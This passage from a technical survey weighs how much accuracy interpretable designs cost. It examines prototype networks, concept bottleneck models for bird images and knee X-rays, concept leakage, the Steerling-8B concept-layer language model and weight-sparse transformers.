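| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks and lowered that of the other four by at most 3.5 points. The best model with prototypes was 2.1 points less accurate than the best model without them. That difference is small but probably real, since repeated training runs differed by only a few tenths of a point.

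The paper's stronger claim is that combined prototype networks can match some leading black boxes. Adding up the scores of three prototype networks gave 84.8% accuracy, about the same as the 85.1% of a leading black box of the time. But this compares three networks with one, and the paper doesn't report the accuracy of three unmodified networks combined. Interpreting the combined model also requires reading up to thirty prototypes per species. On uncropped pictures, the best combination reached 80.8%, while other deep networks reached as much as 86.5%. Results were similar on photographs of 196 car models. Single prototype networks came within three points of their unmodified versions, and three combined reached 91.4%, compared with 91.3% to 92.8% for leading rivals.

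### Predicting through named concepts

A radiologist may want to know whether a model graded a knee as severely arthritic because it detected a bone spur, and what it would have predicted without one. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) designed networks that let the radiologist check both. One part, $g$, turns the picture $x$ into scores for concepts that people have named in advance. A second part, $h$, predicts the label $y$ from those scores alone. The training pictures must come with both the label and the true concept values $c$.

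There are two errors to reduce, one in the label and one in the concepts, and the "joint" version minimises their weighted sum over all training pictures:

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(h(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

A small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that helps it predict the label. The "sequential" version trains $g$ on the concepts alone, then fits $h$ to $g$'s scores. The "independent" version trains $h$ on the true concept values, and $h$ receives predicted values only when the model is used.

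Koh and colleagues tested the three versions on the birds, using 112 attributes, and on about 36,000 knee X-ray records, using ten clinical features such as joint space narrowing. The knee figures below are root mean square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3, so lower is better.

| Model | Birds: accuracy | Knees: error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 0.418 |
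| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 83.8% | 0.425 |

The network in the last row was trained on the same concept labels but was not required to base its predictions on them. It is a fairer comparison for the joint bottleneck than the ordinary network, which was trained without those labels. The joint bottleneck is 3.7 points less accurate than this network on birds and equally accurate on knees.

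The knee result occurred because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the severity grade, so the concepts contain most of what determines the label. Doctors had already defined the useful features, as clerks and analysts had for arrest records. The bottleneck also reduced the data needed. With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential version matched an ordinary network trained on all of them.

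A user can also correct a concept and see the prediction change. Koh and colleagues simulated this with a program that looked up the recorded value, and no radiologist took part. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, corrections improved the independent and sequential versions but not the joint one, which was the most accurate. Corrections did improve a modified joint model, but its accuracy was only 77.6%, about five points below the ordinary network's.

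Concepts can also raise accuracy when conditions change. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as sky for every robin, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 37.3% and the joint bottleneck's to 51.8%. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and the advantage depends on choosing concepts that the background does not affect.

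### Larger datasets

Most image datasets lack the attribute labels that the bird photographs have. ImageNet, the usual test of general image recognition, sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 categories. In recent concept bottlenecks for such data, a language model lists attributes for each category name, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each attribute matches a picture. CLIP is trained to give a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers), so the score for "striped tail" is the similarity between the picture's embedding and the phrase's.

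Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-category version of ImageNet. Their black-box baseline is a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained network. The concept model uses the same features and also learns to match the baseline's outputs. They tried four vision-language models with each pretrained network.

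| Pretrained network | Black-box baseline | Concept model, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 85.6% to 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 89.3% to 92.2% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 88.4% to 93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 93.6% to 96.1% |

With the best pairing, the loss is about half a point for the three stronger networks, less than in the original bird experiments. With a poorly chosen vision-language model, it is three to six points. The loss also depends on the task. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the concept model built on ResNet-50 reached 35.4%, about twelve points below the baseline's 47.3%. For the full ImageNet, Tapli and colleagues report 81.6%. They compare this with earlier concept models, the best of which reached 84.0%, but not with an unrestricted classifier on the same network, so the loss at that scale can't be determined from this figure.

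Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, arrange the concepts in a tree. They represent each ImageNet category by the average CLIP embedding of its pictures, and each broader category by the average of the categories below it. Each concept is the difference between a category's embedding and its parent's, such as polar bear minus bear. For a new picture, the method searches down from the root for the chain of concepts, such as animal, mammal, cat, whose weighted sum best reproduces the picture's embedding. It follows several chains at once so that it can recover from an early mistake. A linear classifier then predicts the category from the concepts in the chain.

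Nguyen and colleagues describe their method's accuracy on ImageNet as "competitive", and with 25 training pictures per category it beat the other interpretable methods. However, the black box in their comparison is a fairly weak baseline that assigns each picture to the category with the nearest average embedding. The explanations are also limited, since someone who wonders why the system classified a picture as a cat learns that it first classified it as a mammal. Nguyen and colleagues can describe the differences in words, such as "thick matte white fur blending with snow" for the polar bear, but GPT-5 wrote that phrase afterwards from the nearest of many candidate descriptions, and the ten nearest included "white cue ball".

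*AnyBottle* (2026) claims to eliminate the loss of accuracy. Its concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first network's features into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. On six datasets, the method matched or beat the black box it learned from. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier over the same components.

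These results support Rudin's weaker claim about vision, that some forms of interpretability reduce accuracy only a little. They provide less evidence about how much a user can learn from the concepts.

### What a concept score carries

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to distinguish goldfinches from a species of warbler that also has a yellow belly. Both birds should get the same "yellow belly" score. But during training, the network may learn to output 0.97 for goldfinches and 0.91 for warblers, and the label step may learn to split them at 0.94. A user who reads the scores sees two yellow bellies and cannot tell how the model separated the birds. This is called concept leakage, where a concept's score carries information about something other than that concept.

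Leakage also means that a user's accurate correction can make the prediction wrong. If a user confirms that the warbler's belly is yellow by setting the score to 1, the score crosses the threshold and the prediction changes to goldfinch.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent the leakage in this example, but not in every case. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) traced the problems they observed to graded scores like these, but concluded that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take. With many yes-or-no concepts, the pattern of answers can encode the category.

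Tapli and colleagues found an extreme case. Many recent bottlenecks compute the concepts from the network's features $z$ with one matrix, $W_c$, and the label from the concepts with another, $W_f$. The prediction is then

$$W_f W_c\, z = W z,$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier with a detour. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and with terms from Roman law, and the models still classified over 85% of ImageNet100 pictures correctly. Anyone who judged these models by accuracy alone would have credited the concepts with work they weren't doing.

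Tapli and colleagues' repair puts a non-linear step between the features and the concepts. Using random strings as concepts then lowers accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts matters again. But accuracy with these meaningless concepts is still around 60%, on a task where guessing gives 1%. Tapli and colleagues say that their improved models need further checks for leakage.

Some designers openly add a residual channel, a path that lets information reach the output without passing through the concepts. This recovers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Koh and colleagues had already warned that after a user corrects a concept, the channel may still carry the old evidence about it.

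### An audit of the bird benchmark

The labels also weaken the bird results. Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels on individual pictures unreliable, so they took a majority vote within each species and gave all its pictures the same 112 labels. If most crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow picture gets that label, even one in which the wings are hidden. A network can then get every concept right by recognising the species and outputting its attributes, whereas a bottleneck is supposed to guarantee that the network works out the species from the concepts.

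Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how far this happens in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The species-wide answers agree with the notes on the individual picture about 82% of the time, so a model that followed the notes exactly would score about 82% on the concepts. The joint bottleneck scored 94.8%. They take this as a sign that it predicts what is typical of the species rather than what the picture shows.

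They also trained classifiers on the notes for each picture, without the image. The best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the joint bottleneck. A single paid online worker annotated each picture, with many mistakes, and a network can detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no note leaves out, so the gap doesn't prove that half the accuracy is illegitimate. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as a rough reference level, not a ceiling.

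To find the source of the extra accuracy, the researchers limited how much of the image each concept score could use. In a standard ResNet-50, a single feature may depend on nearly the whole image. They replaced the ResNet-50 with networks whose features each depend on one small square of the image, and measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify the species from the concept scores alone.

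| What each feature can draw on | Concepts correct | Species correct, from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| A square of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A square of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A square of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the species information in the concept scores therefore came from outside any small patch. Some of it may be legitimate evidence for the concepts, since a wing's shape doesn't fit into 33 pixels. Changing the network may also alter more than the patch size. Still, of the models in the study, the one with the 33-pixel limit comes closest to a bottleneck whose scores contain only information about the named concepts, and it is 29 points less accurate than the unrestricted version. When Saralajew and colleagues also used the species labels to train its concepts, as in joint training, its species accuracy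 rose to 55% and its concept accuracy fell to 70.6%.

### Whether the evidence is where a person would look

Each score in the 33-pixel model comes from one known square, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether that square lay near the right part of the bird. With species-wide labels, the square with the strongest evidence was close to the head for 80% of the head attributes checked, but close to the body for only 18% of the body attributes. The head identifies a species best, and the model used it in place of the body, wings and tail. After training on the picture-by-picture notes, the figures were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

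A second test blurred the part of the image that a concept names. If the score for "red wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower it. Saralajew and colleagues applied this test to a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers but shows the user a single score. Blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random patch did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, with almost no change in the concept scores that a user would see.

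Prototype networks are open to the same doubt. They measure similarity as a distance between two lists of numbers, and training shapes that measure using only species labels, not human judgments of similarity. Two patches could therefore match because of a texture or brightness that a viewer would ignore. The location of the match is also uncertain. ProtoPNet stretches its seven-by-seven grid of similarities over the picture and draws a box around the strongest area. Saralajew and colleagues note that a deep network's features need not line up with the image, so a box around the head does not guarantee that the match depended on the head.

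Chen and colleagues give encouraging examples, such as a prototype whose closest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. But they chose not to measure the interpretability of the network's parts, so the examples don't test whether users understand the model.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) address another problem with prototypes, which is that those for a single category often repeat one another. They obtain distinct parts by clustering the features of large pretrained vision models, and they introduce scores for how distinctive and comprehensive the resulting explanations are. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define separate measures for label information that leaks into the concepts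 and for information that leaks between concepts, so designers can now at least report leakage alongside accuracy. Other methods add a training loss that rewards evidence from the right place, but according to Saralajew and colleagues, this encourages the model to use such evidence without guaranteeing that it will. The 33-pixel limit does guarantee that the evidence is local, but the model still relied on the wrong part of the bird.

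The knee X-ray result is less vulnerable to these objections than the bird result. The X-rays' concept labels describe each individual image, so a network can't get every concept right by recognising the grade and outputting a fixed list for it. In the independent version, the label step was trained on the radiologists' readings instead of the network's scores, so it couldn't learn to use extra information hidden in those scores. That version's error was 0.435, against 0.441 for the ordinary network, a difference well within the variation between training runs. This is the clearest case of a readable last step without losing accuracy, on a medical task where the concepts practically define the answer. However, the study didn't test whether blurring a bone spur lowers its score, so we don't know whether the network detects spurs from the evidence a radiologist would use.

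Given good pretrained features and a suitable list of concepts, image classifiers have gained a readable last step while losing at most a few points of accuracy. In the bird models, however, the evidence suggests that not every named feature means what its name implies, and enforcing part of that meaning lowered accuracy substantially. None of these designs makes every step readable or the inner mechanism traceable.

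## What does it cost to route a language model's predictions through named concepts?

The bird and X-ray classifiers chose from a fixed list of labels, so their designers could write down ten or a hundred concepts relevant to the choice. A language model has to continue any text, whether a proof, a recipe or a legal threat, and no short list of concepts covers all of that. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, used a very long list for Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The model breaks each prediction down into contributions from concepts, more than 33,000 of which have names. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, conclude that this lowers performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models get larger. If they are right, Rudin's conclusion may extend well beyond tables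 and pictures. All their measurements come from the company, which also offers a product built on the model, but it has released the model, so outsiders can test it.

### A list of 33,732 concepts

Before training, the team had to produce the concepts and a large amount of text labelled with them, which they did with an automated pipeline called Atlas.

1. They sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million short passages. Mistral Small, a language model from another company, tagged each passage with words for its subject, purpose and tone. This gave about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
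2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fell into the same group. The team dropped about 17,000 incoherent groups, had Mistral Small name the others, and merged near-duplicates. With a few extra labels for tone, demographic references and AI alignment, the list came to 33,732 entries.
3. They trained a small model to recognise the concepts and ran it over the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

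Most of the concepts are topics, such as gradient descent or Mediterranean cuisine, and 38% belong to science. Only eight of the labels concern alignment.

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues also had people check the names. Nine annotators looked at 100 concepts, seeing only the words most characteristic of each concept's passages. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. Annotators then rated several candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names borrowed from neighbouring concepts 2.72 or less. Atlas's names therefore describe the passages fairly well, but the study did not test whether Steerling's score for a concept responds to what the name describes,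 which was the weak point of the bird models.

### One score as a sum

At each position in a text, a language model's network produces a list of numbers, $h$, that summarises the context. Steerling's list has 4,096 entries. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next has a list of its own, $W_y$, and the token's score is the product $h^\top W_y$. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. Steerling's concept layer sits just before this last step and splits $h$ into three parts:

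$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Here $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network detects named concept $i$, and $K_i$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the concept. The second sum does the same for 101,196 further concepts, which the network develops during training and which have no names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits in the same way:

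$$\text{score}_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Suppose the text so far is "The striker scored a late" and the candidate is "goal". The numbers and concepts in this example are invented.

| Part of the sum | Strength × effect on "goal" | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Named: association football | 0.9 × 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Named: sports reporting | 0.6 × 1.0 | 0.60 |
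| Named: personal finance | 0.1 × −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Unnamed concept no. 512 | 0.8 × 1.5 | 1.20 |
| Unnamed concept no. 70,301 | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Residual | | 0.40 |
| Total | | 4.70 |

If "penalty" totals 3.70, one point less than "goal", then "goal" is $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely. Deleting the football term, with the others unchanged, would lower the score for "goal" by exactly 2.25. A reader can calculate this with the same kind of arithmetic as in the FICO credit model, without needing a separate explanation method to estimate it.

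The sum is exact, though, only because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The three parts would add up to $h$ even if every named concept contributed nothing. The concept layer therefore excludes hardly any models, so under Dziugaite and colleagues' theory it shouldn't reduce accuracy much.

Any loss of accuracy comes from how Guide Labs trains the model. Extra terms in the training loss penalise the network for missing a passage's labelled concepts, for leaving too much to the residual, and for overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Training also switches the residual off at random, in 10% of cases at first and 30% later. For much of training, the correct labels replace the network's own concept scores about half the time or more, partly to discourage concept leakage. In the last stages, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to any prediction.

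Most language models are autoregressive, adding one token at a time from left to right. Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in any order. It learned to do this by restoring hidden tokens. To find out how much a word in the prompt mattered, a user can compare the word with a blank, an input the network was trained on. The model can also retrieve training passages similar to its output, though Madsen and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't show that those passages caused the output.

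### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models, autoregressive and diffusion, each with and without the concept layer. All used the same data and the same optimiser. For each family they fixed four compute budgets, where compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and at each budget they traded model size against the amount of text to find the lowest loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. They then fitted power laws to the four best points of each family:

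$$\text{best loss} = a\,C^{\alpha_L}, \qquad \text{best size} = b\,C^{\alpha_P},$$

where $C$ is compute. A more negative $\alpha_L$ means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. A further fit to all the runs estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets.

| Family | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ | Loss at unlimited scale |
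|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

An appendix gives this exponent as 0.686 in its text but 0.503 in the table beside it. Only 0.686 fits the text's description of how the exponent changed in the last phase of training.

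Madsen and colleagues read these results as a "small, fixed per-backbone offset" rather than a penalty that grows with scale. Guide Labs' shorter account under the same title, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the slope is the same with and without concepts, with a small constant gap between the two.

In both pairs, the concept models have the steeper fitted loss exponent, and the intervals don't overlap. If these trends continued, every tenfold increase in compute would improve a concept model's loss relative to its ordinary counterpart's by about 2% for autoregressive models and 4% for diffusion models, so the concept models would eventually have lower loss. The fitted final losses in the last column are also much lower for the concept models. But with unlimited size and data, an ordinary network could compute anything a concept model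 can, so its final loss can't really be higher. Concept labels can still help a model of a given size, as they slightly helped an ordinary network on the birds. The very wide intervals in the last column suggest that the data hardly constrain the final losses.

The line through the points probably starts too high and looks too steep because of the size of the concept library, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. The library has the same number of concepts in every model, so the concept layer takes up a larger share of the parameters in smaller models. It makes up 89% of the total in the smallest model, which has 9 million parameters in its main network, more than half in a model with 86 million, and about 4% in Steerling. Small concept models therefore use much of their capacity for the library and do worse than they otherwise would.

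This distortion makes the concept models' slopes look steeper than they are, by an unknown amount. The true slopes could equal those of the ordinary models, as they would if the penalty were fixed, or they could be a little shallower. If the true exponent were shallower by 0.005, a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the ratio of the concept model's loss to its twin's by about 3.5%. At the fitted autoregressive slope, making that up would take roughly 1.8 times the compute. A growing penalty of this size could easily go undetected in the experiment.

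The test also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list run from $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations for the ordinary models, a factor of 17, and from $10^{19}$ to $3.1\times10^{20}$ for the concept models, a factor of 31. The two ranges overlap only between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$. Steerling took $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations, 760 times as many as the largest ordinary model in the comparison.

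They do have one test at that scale. They used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict Steerling's loss, and the prediction of 2.61 was close to the actual 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) means that Steerling gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability than predicted, on a geometric average. A power law without a floor on the loss missed by 0.47 nats. The result suggests that a developer can forecast how well a large concept model will do. But it doesn't measure the gap between concept models and ordinary ones, because the company reports no otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without the concept layer. The error of 0.11 nats is also significant, since lowering the loss by that much would take almost 1.8 times the compute at the concept models' fitted slope, and more if the curve flattens out, as the better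 prediction assumes.

### Steerling against other open models

Madsen and colleagues had no otherwise identical model without named concepts, so they compare Steerling with open models of about the same size, which took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train. The table gives scores as percentages on seven standard tests. Two test mathematics: GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and MATH has harder competition problems. The table shows these results separately from the average over the other five tests, which cover knowledge, science questions and common sense.

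| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | All seven tests | Five tests without mathematics | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 | 44.4 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 13.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 | 17.4 | 6.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 67.5 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 24.3 |
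| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 48.7 | 16.0 |

Steerling's average over all seven tests is about six points below that of the other models, or 11% in relative terms, which Madsen and colleagues round to "within approximately 10%". They add that it is ahead of models with comparable budgets. That is true of LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, but only because of Steerling's mathematics scores. The team gave Steerling extra mathematical material in a short second stage of training, and its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4. On the five tests outside mathematics, it has the lowest average in the table.

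LLaDA is the most similar model, since it is also a diffusion model and used about twice Steerling's compute. It scored ten points higher over the seven tests. The two models also differ in their training data and recipe, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues found, for instance, that they had hidden too many tokens in the second half of the main training run. Steerling's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter over that period and recovered in the second stage. They also report that the main training data contained too little mathematics and code. An ordinary model trained in the same way might have had the same problems.

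Steerling fell further behind the stronger models after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer requests. On a partly different set of six tests, Steerling then averaged 33.6, LLaDA 54.7, LLaMA 3 55.4 and LLaMA 2 27.9. Some of this gap may again come from the training recipe. The benchmarks do show that a model with a concept layer can match the weaker open models of its size, which was not certain beforehand.

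### How much runs through the names?

A low cost would mean little if the named concepts did little of the work. Madsen and colleagues measure what they call the concept contribution. For each prediction they take the absolute size of the named, unnamed and residual parts of the score and compute

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|}.$$

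The concepts' contribution averages 0.876 in the base model, before instruction tuning. This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't mean that named concepts explain 88% of each prediction. In the invented example, the named part is 2.80 points, the unnamed part 1.50 and the residual 0.40, so the contribution is 4.30/4.70, or 0.91, while the named share is only 0.60. If the named part were 0.30 and the unnamed part 4.00, the contribution would still be 0.91. The paper doesn't report the named share separately, although someone who wanted to read the model would ask for it first and the team could compute it from the same three numbers.

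Using absolute values is another problem, because large positive and negative parts can cancel in the score but not in the formula. If the named concepts add 6 points, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the score is 2. Half of that comes from the residual, but the formula gives a concept contribution of 11/12, or 0.92.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that the whole score came from named and unnamed concepts. Performance suffered from the start. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short text, accuracy was about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. The team kept the residual, partly because they couldn't tell how this drop in performance would change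 in larger models.

The stricter model still had its hundred thousand unnamed concepts. Guide Labs does not report training a model whose predictions depend on the named concepts alone, which would be the counterpart of the bird and X-ray bottlenecks. It therefore has not measured, at any scale, how much accuracy such a model would lose. The residual experiment suggests that the loss would be substantial, because removing the unnamed concepts as well would take away much more.

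To check whether a concept's name is accurate, one can list the tokens whose scores the concept raises most and judge whether they fit the name. Steerling's concepts averaged 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the grade for tokens that mostly represent the concept with minor noise. Mistral Small, which had also named the concepts, assigned the grades.

A more direct test is steering, in which the team adds a concept's list of numbers to the network's internal state. This should move the text towards that concept. In a trial with 72 random concepts, a judge (Mistral Small again) rated the concept's presence at 0.03 out of 2 without steering and 1.07 with it, which is good evidence that the concepts affect the output in roughly the way their names suggest. At that stage, steering failed to bring out about a third of the concepts at any strength, and the steered text read worse. After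 the team trained the model on steering, the concept rating rose to 1.25 and the quality rating rose from 0.97 to 1.06. The combined rating was then 1.15, compared with 1.16 for asking for the concept in the prompt before that training.

None of this rules out leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The sum would still be correct, even though the name left out part of what the concept carries. With 33,732 lists of 4,096 numbers each, the named concepts could in principle rebuild almost any internal state, much as random strings worked as image concepts for Tapli and colleagues. The limit of 32 named concepts per prediction makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. One useful check, similar to blurring a bird's wing, would be to edit the text so that a concept no longer applies and see how its score changes.

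Madsen and colleagues measure the overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and they count it among four signs that models become easier to understand as they grow. All four improved with compute across the small models. For Steerling, the evidence on overlap is mixed. Its overlap was 1.55, where lower is better. That was better than the 2.16 predicted by a fit that used compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a fuller fit, which treated size and data separately and matched the small diffusion models better. Overlap rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning, which produces the version a developer would deploy.

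Even if all the names were accurate, they would make only the last step readable. The 32 layers that compute the concept scores are still a black box because they are too complicated for a person to follow. Madsen and colleagues don't claim the whole model is understandable, and Guide Labs calls it "not a fully transparent model". The concepts are also mostly topics, which limits what the last step can explain. If the model gives the wrong drug dose in answer to a medical question, the sum may show that cardiology and drug dosage contributed most to the wrong word. A doctor would have guessed that from the question, and would want to know why the network produced that dose.

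### Other designs and the distance to frontier systems

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They try to derive interpretable models from first principles, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones. This is the right kind of comparison, and Steerling lacks one at full size, but a match between two equivalent models doesn't show how either would compare with the strongest systems. The two projects are also not entirely separate, since Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for comments on their manuscript.

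The theory is a useful standard for judging Steerling. It assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and sets three conditions for that user to understand a model.

- The model and the user must mean the same thing by each concept.
- Fixing the concepts must fix the output, so that nothing outside them can change a prediction.
- The model must combine concepts in a way that the user can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, however clear each condition is.

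The alignment and steering results suggest that Steerling partly meets the first condition. It fails the second if "concepts" means only the named ones, because two contexts with identical named scores can lead to different words through the unnamed concepts and the residual. On the third, a sum of up to 160 terms is easy to check with a computer but tedious for a person to read, and 128 of those terms may have no name. Barbiero and colleagues would allow the answer to depend on the user, so an auditor with software and enough time might accept an explanation that a patient could not.

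Earlier concept models for language used a much narrower range of concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT define the concepts for particular tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews or sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. A short list is enough for tasks like these, as ten clinical features were for the knee X-rays. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for training a general language model.

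PRISM, by Ley and colleagues (2026), uses prototypes instead of named concepts. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, the model forms each prediction from a weighted mixture of a few learned prototypes, each representing a group of similar training examples. A user who questions an output can look up the examples behind it about 500 times faster than with the standard methods for estimating which training examples influenced a model. The prototypes resemble the bird classifier's stored heads and wings, and they raise the same doubt about what the network treats as similar. According to Madsen and colleagues, PRISM and the other earlier designs are all substantially smaller than Steerling.

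Steerling is a small model. LLaMA 3 8B, the most heavily trained model in the comparison, was trained with about 16 times as much compute, and it was itself a small open model in 2024. Frontier systems solve nearly all of the math problems in GSM8K, while Steerling solves less than half. Before instruction tuning, Steerling solved 8.5% of the short programming tasks in HumanEval. After tuning, it scored 29.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which guessing gives 25%. The performance lost by using named concepts might be quite different in a system that spends hours repairing software, because that work depends less on topics and more on the steps of reasoning.

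Madsen and colleagues think their scaling laws make a frontier-grade interpretable model feasible. They calculate that the concept layer, which makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters, would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's. The calculation assumes that the concept library stays at its present size, but they aim to reach millions of concepts, and a more capable model presumably needs more concepts. In Steerling, each named concept uses two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one to represent it, so a million named concepts would need 8.2 billion parameters, about as many as the whole model has now. The team could compress these lists, as it already does for the unnamed concepts. In a small trial, that compression lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80 and left more of each prediction to the residual.

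## What does it cost to make a language model's inner workings traceable?

Steerling-8B's concept layer makes the last step of a prediction readable, but not the 32 layers before it. Designers have to restrict the network itself to make such layers traceable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all their connections missing. They could then follow a few simple computations from the first token to the answer, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability.

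Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each position in the list is called a channel. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons combine the numbers within one token's list. In an ordinary, or dense, network, every neuron connects to every channel, so even a simple behaviour involves a huge number of connections. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a dense network packs the computations of a much larger, sparser network into too few neurons, so the computations overlap.

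### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues changed the training rule. If $W$ is one of the network's weight matrices and $\Delta W$ is the change that an ordinary training step would make, their step is

$$W \leftarrow \text{top}_k(W + \Delta W),$$

where $\text{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. The number $k$ shrinks over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. The optimiser still computes a change for every missing connection, so one can return if its change is large enough. One part of the model stays dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token, because people can read such a table directly.

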